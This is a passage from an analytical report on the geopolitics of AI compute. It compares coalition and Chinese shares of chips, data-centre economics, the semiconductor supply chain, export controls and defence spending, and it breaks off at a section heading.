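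Japan, South Korea, India and Australia together hold at most 13 percent of the AI compute, and probably far less, because that 13 percent also includes the shares of the Gulf states, Southeast Asia, Canada and Taiwan.

| Member | Current compute | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under 5% | Several public "gigafactories"; private sites of a gigawatt in France and Portugal |
| United Kingdom | Part of Europe's 5% | "AI Growth Zones" with faster grid connections; a site of over 500 MW |
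| Japan | Marginal in 2025 | Sites of several hundred megawatts |
| South Korea | No large cluster known to be running in mid-2026 | Sites of 3 GW and 1 GW |
| India | Unclear | Sites of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW |
| Australia | No large cluster known to be running in mid-2026 | A gigawatt-scale project |

The Australian entry may reflect poor information more than a lack of chips. Murphy (2026) reported in *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?* that Australia bought enough high-end chips from Taiwan in early 2026 to shift its trade balance.

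On these figures, the coalition has between 77 and 90 percent of the world's AI compute. Without the United States, it has between 5 and 18 percent, or 0.5 to 1.8 times as much as China, and the lower half of that range is more likely. The coalition's nominal GDP without the United States is 1.85 times China's.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest American data-centre companies, raised their combined share of the world's compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone has about 25 percent, equivalent to some five million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. The other four American companies and all Chinese companies together hold about half, and the remaining owners combined hold roughly as much as Google.

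Even the leading AI developers depend on these companies. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Owners' shares are therefore a poor guide to who runs the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates for chip users.

No government owns this compute the way it owns a navy. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor its operations in a country are enough to give that country's government control. The United States has both for most of the world's AI compute. Other members mostly host data centers owned by American companies. Their governments can tax and inspect these data centers and require that certain data stay in the country, but they cannot make the owner share a model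 or send the next generation of chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic about what a host can achieve. They compare compute to oil and suggest that a bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real damage by threatening to switch it off. The comparison seems strained, because an oil exporter that stops pumping keeps its reserves, while an idle data centre loses value every month and its owner can put the next chips elsewhere. At the current growth rate of world compute, the host would lose most of its bargaining power within a year or two.

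### The Carnegie model of a data centre

The United States dominates AI compute partly because it builds data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. A site of that size is large, but now too small to train the most advanced models.

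They assume that the owner fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 chips, replaces them every four years and runs the site for 12. Each chip initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. At full capacity the site takes in nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. They subtract the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from this revenue, add an estimate of the business's value after 12 years, and discount everything to the present at 6 percent a year. For each country, they average a case in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which gas turbines or engines on the site supply power until the connection arrives.

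An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions. The authors then changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| Typical state tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

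Delay costs more than anything else in the table, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising electricity. The advice is sensible, though the figure behind it is less of a discovery than it appears. A year's delay mostly moves the same stream of income one year into the future. If a project is worth V and the discount rate is r, the loss is

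V × (1 − 1/(1 + r)) = $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $570 million,

which is almost exactly the model's result. With a rate of 3 percent, the same $10 billion project would lose about $290 million, less than the listed cost of doubling electricity prices. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out what may matter most to an AI developer, which is that a rival with working chips can train a better model in the meantime.

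Build time, measured from a project's approval or announcement to its first running chips, is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Germany's grid is among the most congested in Europe, and more than half of South Korea's recent grid upgrades have run late. American developers cut the typical wait for power from 30 months to 18 by installing their own gas turbines.

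The UAE ranks first in the model, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the United States, and Germany ranks last. A year's delay would push the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in the model's scenario of a long conflict, the UAE falls to sixth.

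Such large movements from a single year suggest that the ranking is fragile, especially since the paper reports only moderate-to-low confidence in its build times outside the United States. Its figure for India's grid rests mainly on two projects by one company.

Another problem is that the model uses the same data centre revenue for every country. In the paper's own check of cloud prices, most of the countries were within 10 percent of each other, but South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to a site's value. If that ratio held for larger rises, South Korean prices would raise a site's value by almost 40 percent, while the country's slower construction lowers it by only about 7 percent. Prices may fall once more sites open, and slow construction may be why they are high. Still, South Korea is probably a more attractive location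 than the model implies.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper, supports part of the argument. It models trade in computing services among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because processors sell at world prices. Cheap power is therefore a small advantage in this model too. A lack of credibility holds back many low-cost countries, where credibility means stable rules, enforceable data protection, access to finance and good political relations with buyers. Japan, Australia and most of Europe should do well on these criteria, though time is their main handicap.

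### What allied sites would add

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a "compute coalition" of democracies, a loose network with faster approval of one another's investments, common rules for AI developers and preferential access to chips. Allies would contribute sites, electricity and capital, and spreading construction over several countries might reduce the growing opposition to data centres in American towns and state legislatures. Data-protection laws and applications that need fast responses will require some computing close to the user anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also consider allied territory safer than the Gulf, which has close ties to Beijing and a war nearby.

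The European Commission originally planned up to five AI gigafactories, public-private computing centres with around 100,000 AI chips each. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later no construction had started. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven gigafactories at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. If the chips were GB200s, five gigafactories would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has today.

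France has picked sites with planning work already done, including four next to power stations. Britain hopes its growth zones will shorten grid connections by up to five years. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the tax holiday is an expensive way to attract an industry that mainly wants to build quickly.

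Even if most announced projects go ahead, Europe's share of the world's AI compute may not grow much. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 in 2031, but that its share of the world total will be about 5 percent at both dates, with a brief rise to 8 percent in between. World capacity would grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370. That forecast is on the high side, and all such figures include projects that may never be finished.

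More important for the coalition, new sites do not increase the supply of AI chips, because manufacturers are already producing them at close to full capacity. Sending a processor to Portugal leaves one fewer for places like Texas. Europe 2031 works through a case in which Europe triples its share of compute to 15 percent by 2031, with about nine percentage points coming from the United States, one and a half from China, and a smaller amount from elsewhere. Most of the effort would therefore redistribute compute within the coalition and hardly change the combined total. European governments would still have good reasons to pursue it, since it would give them more influence and some protection against losing access.

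Allied sites add to total compute only if American chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of power, which could well happen. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that power is the company's biggest problem. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity and, by one estimate, added the equivalent of only 50 gigawatts of constant supply between 2000 and 2023. Epoch expects AI data centres worldwide to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Yet British, South Korean and German sites currently take longer to open than American ones, so sending chips there would not get them running sooner. For now, allied sites are useful mainly as a backup, but the case for them becomes much stronger if local opposition or grid queues add a year to American projects.

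Capital is a weaker argument for the allies' importance. European listed companies are worth about $18 trillion, but America's largest technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 and have not yet needed allied governments to help pay for them. The allies add to the number of chips mainly through their firms that make memory, processors and the machines that print chips.

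### China's electricity and the Horinger data centre

China, by contrast, has ample electricity but too few chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make. The coalition's members together generate more than China's 9,500 terawatt-hours a year, but they cannot send electricity to one another across an ocean.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the project from satellite images, company statements and rooftop cooling equipment. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, a pace that compares well with American sites. By August 2026 three AI buildings held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's Ascend chips, about a fourteenth of the compute at Colossus 2. The buildings had 170 megawatts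 of power for computing equipment and had cost $6.4 billion.

Ascend chips also use more electricity for the same work. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with around 1,000 at a site with Nvidia's GB200 chips. China's share of world compute therefore looks larger when analysts measure it in gigawatts. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11 percent in gigawatts and 5 percent in H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of the rack space at Horinger is empty, based on a reported figure for the district. A chip shortage would explain this, although new data centres often take time to fill.

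China can easily supply the extra electricity. Fourteen data centres like Horinger would match Colossus 2 and use about 2.4 gigawatts, or a quarter of one percent of the country's annual generation. Filling them with chips would be much harder, because they would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as all Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Imports could close the gap faster. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that an American rule of January 2026 could allow China to buy up to a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. China has spare power and builds quickly, so it could probably put them to use sooner than most of America's allies could.

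## Who makes the chips

No country can make an advanced AI processor alone. An American company designs it, a Taiwanese factory prints it with Dutch machines, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and a second Taiwanese plant joins the parts. China lacks several of these steps, so it has too few chips to use its spare electricity. The coalition has every step if Taiwan is counted, but a step is often done in only one or two countries, and any of those countries could stop production for the others.

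### One processor from design to package

Nvidia's engineers in California designed the B300, one of the company's main AI processors of 2026, using specialised software that arranges billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. According to *The Global Microchip Conflict*, a study from the Indian think tank ORF, the United States leads in this software and in the intellectual property used in chip designs. The four leading designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, are all American.

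Nvidia has no factory. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other firms. By ORF's figures, Taiwan earns more than 60 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and makes over 90 percent of leading-edge chips, which need the most advanced processes in volume production. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 62 percent, presumably because it defines "advanced" more broadly. Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* finds no viable alternative to TSMC for processors at the level Nvidia needs.

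TSMC prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The older machines relevant here use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that each one contains more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by passing the light through a layer of very pure water.

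Printing is only one of hundreds of steps. Other machines deposit thin layers on the wafer, etch parts of them away and check for faults. American and Japanese companies, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, lead in most of these machines. Japan also supplies many of the wafers and chemicals. ORF puts Japan's share of silicon wafers at roughly 90 percent, which looks too high, since the usual estimates are closer to half.

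This process produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic but holds little data. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. The main HBM suppliers are South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's older H200. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the component cost of American AI chips between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent and packaging fell to 15 percent. South Korea therefore probably earns more than Taiwan from the parts of a typical American AI chip.

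In the last step, TSMC mounts the logic dies and the memory on a thin, densely wired slice of silicon, which carries data between them through thousands of short connections. Ordinary packaging cannot fit that many connections.

| Step | Leading country | Its position | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | Home of the four leading designers | Huawei's chips are about four years behind |
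| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 100% | Prototypes only |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands | 98.7% | First home-grown machines |
| Other tools and materials | United States, Japan | Lead in most categories | Strong in etching and deposition |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | Over 90% | Two or more generations behind |
| HBM | South Korea | Two of the three main suppliers | Small but growing output |
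| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Nearly all | Domestic plants serve Huawei |

### How the narrowest step sets the total

Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which total output equals the smallest contribution, fits this chain well, and the smallest contribution has moved from country to country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component the four American designers buy. In late 2024 they bought nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging, which limited the number of finished processors. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and during 2025 the shortage shifted to memory. By the second half of that year the four companies were buying almost all the HBM in the world, and Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. In 2024 and 2025 they used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafer capacity, with most of the rest going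 to phones and computers.

While memory chips are in short supply, another TSMC factory would add few AI processors. As Hirshleifer's theory predicts, some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines from ASML.

The same structure gives individual governments a lot of power over their partners. If South Korea stopped memory exports, Micron could replace only part of the loss, and assembly in Taiwan would slow within weeks or months, depending on stocks. A Dutch export ban would take longer to have an effect, because the machines already in Taiwan would keep working until they needed parts or repairs. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be the fastest and most damaging disruption, and it could happen without any coalition government changing its policy.

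A member that stopped the chip supply chain would also suffer. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and TSMC is among its most important customers. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* describes the European and Taiwanese industries as deeply interdependent. A deliberate stoppage by a member is therefore unlikely in ordinary times. It is much more plausible that a member under Chinese pressure would keep supplying its partners but refuse to stop supplying China.

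An embargo is itself a weakest-link good, because it is only as tight as the loosest rule among the coalition members that could supply the item. If the United States and Japan refuse to sell China a type of machine but the Netherlands sells it, China still gets the machine.

### Leading-edge and mature factories

The industry names each generation of its processes in nanometres (nm), although the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, is still at 7 nm in mass production. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the wafer several times with DUV light to draw fine lines, which is slow and makes errors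 more likely. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

Outside Taiwan, only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States come near TSMC's latest processes. Japan and Europe have large chip industries but make little at the leading edge. Washington is trying to move some of this capacity to the United States. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government will provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Vision of Humanity cites a projection that American chipmaking capacity will grow by 203 percent by 2032, but expects Taiwan to remain the critical source of the most advanced chips.

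China is far stronger in mature processes, the older ones used to make chips for cars, appliances and power supplies. It has perhaps a third of world capacity, and its share is rising. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from the congressional commission on relations with China, warns of a coming surge in Chinese output that could drive other producers out of business. These chips are cheap, but most electronic devices need them, including weapons and servers. If American, European and Japanese factories closed because they could not match Chinese prices, the coalition's supply chain would depend partly on China.

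Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no Western country has a big enough home market to prevent this on its own. Chinese firms sell into a large protected market, which lowers their costs and pays for research. Rhodium proposes that allied governments reserve part of their demand for suppliers outside China, through common standards for trusted networks. The idea seems sound for mature chips, where the problem is price rather than know-how, but it would raise chip prices for every manufacturer that joined.

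### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer and has strong state support, so it is the best test of how far the country can get without the missing steps. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total, and at most 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

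A different calculation gives nearly the same answer. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high Huawei production of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve.

Much of this year's output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year.

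| Huawei's chips in 2026 | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei has adapted its designs to these shortages. The 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with their size, roughly

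share of good dies = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 26 percent of the larger dies would work, and 45 percent of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more usable dies from each wafer this way, but each has less room for transistors. The Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

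Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM. Epoch takes the number of wafers that memory makers devote to HBM, allows for defective memory, and multiplies the usable memory by the compute each company pairs with a gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
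| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

On these assumptions, China will have solved much of its memory problem by 2028, but weaker chips will hold it back instead. Comparing the chips on arithmetic favours Nvidia somewhat, because running a large model often depends more on memory bandwidth, and the total bandwidth of Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably achieve less of their rated performance. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

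The Carnegie Endowment puts Chinese production at 1 to 2 percent of American AI chip production, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure. Part of the difference comes from American chips other than Nvidia's. Epoch AI counts two million H100-equivalents of Google's own processors in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Google's chips will add at least five million to Nvidia's 23 million, and Huawei's share will fall to about 3 percent. Foreign memory may account for the rest of the difference. Without the chips that use it, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 2 percent of the combined Nvidia and Google total.

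### Chinese memory and lithography

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects that to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Chinese HBM is still about two generations behind the best Korean product. Other Chinese chip designers will compete with Huawei for the Chinese supply.

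Even so, growth at this pace could matter by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia will have moved far ahead by then, but the lower figure is more than half of what Nvidia is making this year. With that much new compute each year, China could train very capable models, though it could not serve as many users as American firms could.

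Progress in lithography is slower. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says has 90 percent Chinese components. Its power was 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while commercial machines need several hundred. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

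Low and colleagues reach a similar date from ASML's history. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use them in commercial production until 2019. If China's prototypes are now at the 2006 stage, the same 13-year gap would put commercial production in 2039. China may be faster because its engineers can copy a design they know works and the state is spending heavily, but ASML had the world's best suppliers and customers. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as the starting point for forecasting large-scale use of Chinese EUV, and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV.

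Chinese factories began producing immersion DUV machines this summer, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026), so the DUV date may seem late, but they make very few. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares about five Chinese lithography machines a year with ASML's 130. The leading Chinese model also depends on lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. For now, Dutch export licences affect Chinese chip production far more than China's own lithography does.

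### Controls that need several governments

Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2019, and China has never received one. In 2023 the Dutch also restricted some DUV machines, and Japan introduced its own controls on chipmaking equipment. The members disagree about further restrictions. Dutch rules still allow China to buy one of ASML's older immersion models, and ASML's engineers continue to service machines in Chinese factories.

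The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would end much of this trade. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on sales and servicing. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

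Dutch objections have become louder in recent weeks. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions about export controls. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" just before a technology summit on 2 December, and the EU's trade commissioner has also raised serious concerns. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper reported all three statements with evident satisfaction in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). The Dutch object to another country setting their export controls, so the Dutch government could still adopt tighter rules itself.

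South Korea's position is different because Washington has largely acted without its consent. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the American restrictions closed that market. The restrictions cover Korean memory because the factories that make it use American technology. This approach works quickly, but it depends on suppliers needing American parts and customers, and it gives their governments little reason to enforce the rules vigorously.

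### What the H200 decision changed

While asking its partners to sell less to China, Washington decided on 8 December 2025 to permit commercial sales of Nvidia's H200 there, according to MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). Since January 2026, according to Forkast, the Commerce Department has considered licences case by case for chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance under 21,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The H200 scores about 16,000 on this measure, the same as an H100 and roughly twice as much as Huawei's best chip. Exporters must also meet six conditions, including independent laboratory tests and caps on shipments.

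Importing finished processors lets China get around all the production steps it lacks. If China bought a million H200s, the most that IFP thinks the rule might allow, it would get about 141 million gigabytes of HBM, six times as much as the Chinese-made HBM in Huawei's chips this year. Dutch and Korean restrictions on tools and memory lose much of their purpose if the United States supplies the processors that China would have used them to make.

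Sales have so far been much smaller than the rule allows. Forkast considers the rule's conditions so strict that they make the Chinese market unworkable for Nvidia's most advanced hardware, and Beijing has been steering its companies towards domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the company's share of the Chinese AI processor market has fallen to zero. The rule weakened the allies' common position more than it eased China's chip shortage. USCC's *U.S.-China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) had already found that chip controls had become leverage in trade talks. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up billions in sales now has to explain why Washington might trade away its own controls.

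The United States tightened its policy again in November, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips. The BIS (2026) press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Data centres outside China now need a licence if they use such chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too. Qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so a Japanese or European cloud company in Malaysia may need a licence when its American competitor does not.

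H200 licences remain available. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how different policies would change the ratio between compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington sells access to its compute | 7 | 5 | 3 |
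| Washington ends H200 licences and enforces its controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls would make the most difference if Chinese chip output grows slowly, raising the American advantage in 2030 from five to 17. If output grows quickly, strict controls would leave an advantage of only five, the same as a more permissive policy would with slow growth. China's own production therefore matters at least as much as American policy by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely course is a muddle between the two policies.

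### The industry's objection

Chip companies argue that controls make them lose sales to competitors. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimates that a complete break in the chip trade with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion.

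Long's figures imply a smaller loss for the coalition than for the United States. Firms in South Korea, the EU and Japan would pick up $48 billion of the $77 billion in sales that American firms would lose. With Taiwan included, 81 percent of the lost sales would stay among friendly suppliers, and China would get 12 percent. These gains depend on the explicit assumption in ITIF's model that Washington does not extend its controls to foreign products made with American technology, so allied firms could fill the orders that American firms had to refuse. If allied governments joined the embargo, their firms would lose sales too. The sales that allies would gain by staying out are therefore an obstacle to common controls. The model also covers every kind of chip, while actual American controls cover mostly advanced ones.

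Lost revenue is a weaker objection for AI processors in particular. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, so Nvidia can find other buyers for most of the chips it does not sell to China. A fall in demand would change this, but there is no sign of one yet.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues more persuasively that restrictions push Chinese firms to build their own machines faster. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, says much the same about processors. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion this year, and some of that growth comes from customers who would have preferred Nvidia. CFR replies that demand was never Huawei's main difficulty, since SMIC remains stuck at 7 nm because it lacks the tools that the allies withhold. CFR's argument is stronger for the next few years. Beijing was paying for self-reliance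 before the controls and would be unlikely to stop if they ended, but a captive market will help Huawei more once it has enough memory and better factories.

### Which side a supply shock would hurt more

In October Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey used input-output tables, which record how much every industry buys from every other, to model a shock to supplies from Taiwan and a decoupling. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, applies the same kind of table to many countries and separates chips from other electronics.

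The tables capture indirect dependence. Suppose chips account for 40 percent of the cost of a server, and servers for 20 percent of the costs of a cloud company. The company buys no chips itself, but 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent of its costs depend on them. If the matrix A contains all the direct shares, A² contains the links that pass through one other industry, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. Adding them gives the total dependence:

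A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix.

China is highly exposed because its factories assemble a large part of the world's electronics. It takes over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity. Many of those chips leave again inside phones and computers, but Chinese jobs depend on them. The United States is less exposed because it has a smaller electronics industry and a larger service economy, but its chipmakers also rely on China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials and about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

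Input-output models usually assume that firms use inputs in fixed proportions, which suits a sudden shock better than a slow one because firms find substitutes over time. The models can also understate the harm when a cheap part has no substitute. For example, a missing chip that costs a few dollars can keep an otherwise finished car in the factory.

The ratio of 2.7 compares China with the United States alone, and other members of the coalition would probably fare worse. Estimates in Insurance Journal of first-year losses from a war over Taiwan suggest how much worse, though they cover all the war's damage, not just the loss of chips.

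| Economy | Fall in GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

The six coalition economies in the table would lose an average of about 9 percent of their output, close to China's 11 percent. The average is weighted by this year's nominal GDP. South Korea, which makes most of the coalition's HBM, would lose more than twice as large a share of its output as China.

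## Defence spending and what it buys

A war over Taiwan would cost the United States about twice its annual defence spending and South Korea almost nine times its own, so coalition members have good reason to pay for deterrence. Together they spent about $1,750 billion on their armed forces in 2025, 5.2 times China's estimated $336 billion. These figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), whose yearly count is the most widely used.

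| | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Multiple of China's | Real change since 2024 | Real change since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 2.8 | −7.5% | 11% |
| European NATO members | 559 | 1.7 | 16% | 81% |
| India | 92.1 | 0.27 | 8.9% | 39% |
| Japan | 62.2 | 0.19 | 9.7% | 61% |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 0.14 | 2.6% | 30% |
| Australia | 35.3 | 0.11 | 3.0% | 18% |
| **Coalition** | **1,750** | **5.2** | | |
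| Coalition without the United States | 796 | 2.4 | | |
| The four Indo-Pacific members | 237 | 0.71 | | |
| The same without India | 145 | 0.43 | | |
| **China (estimate)** | **336** | **1.0** | **7.4%** | **62%** |

The European row covers slightly different countries from the coalition. It includes Norway, which spent $17 billion, and omits the four EU states outside NATO, which spend little. Its growth rates are for Central and Western Europe, a nearly identical group.

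The coalition's lead over China is wider in defence spending than in GDP because its members spend about 2.4 percent of their GDP on defence, while China spends 1.7 percent. However, the United States accounts for more than half of the coalition's spending. Japan, South Korea and Australia, the three treaty allies in China's region, together spend less than half as much as China.

The fall in US military spending in 2025 was less serious than it looks, because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor and Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year. US spending on nuclear and advanced conventional weapons rose.

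Doshi writes that the coalition spends "more than twice" what China does on defence, although his longer list of members would raise the ratio to 5.4 on SIPRI's figures. He does not explain his figure. A higher estimate of China's spending and an allowance for its lower wages and prices could bring the ratio down that far.

### What China leaves out of its budget

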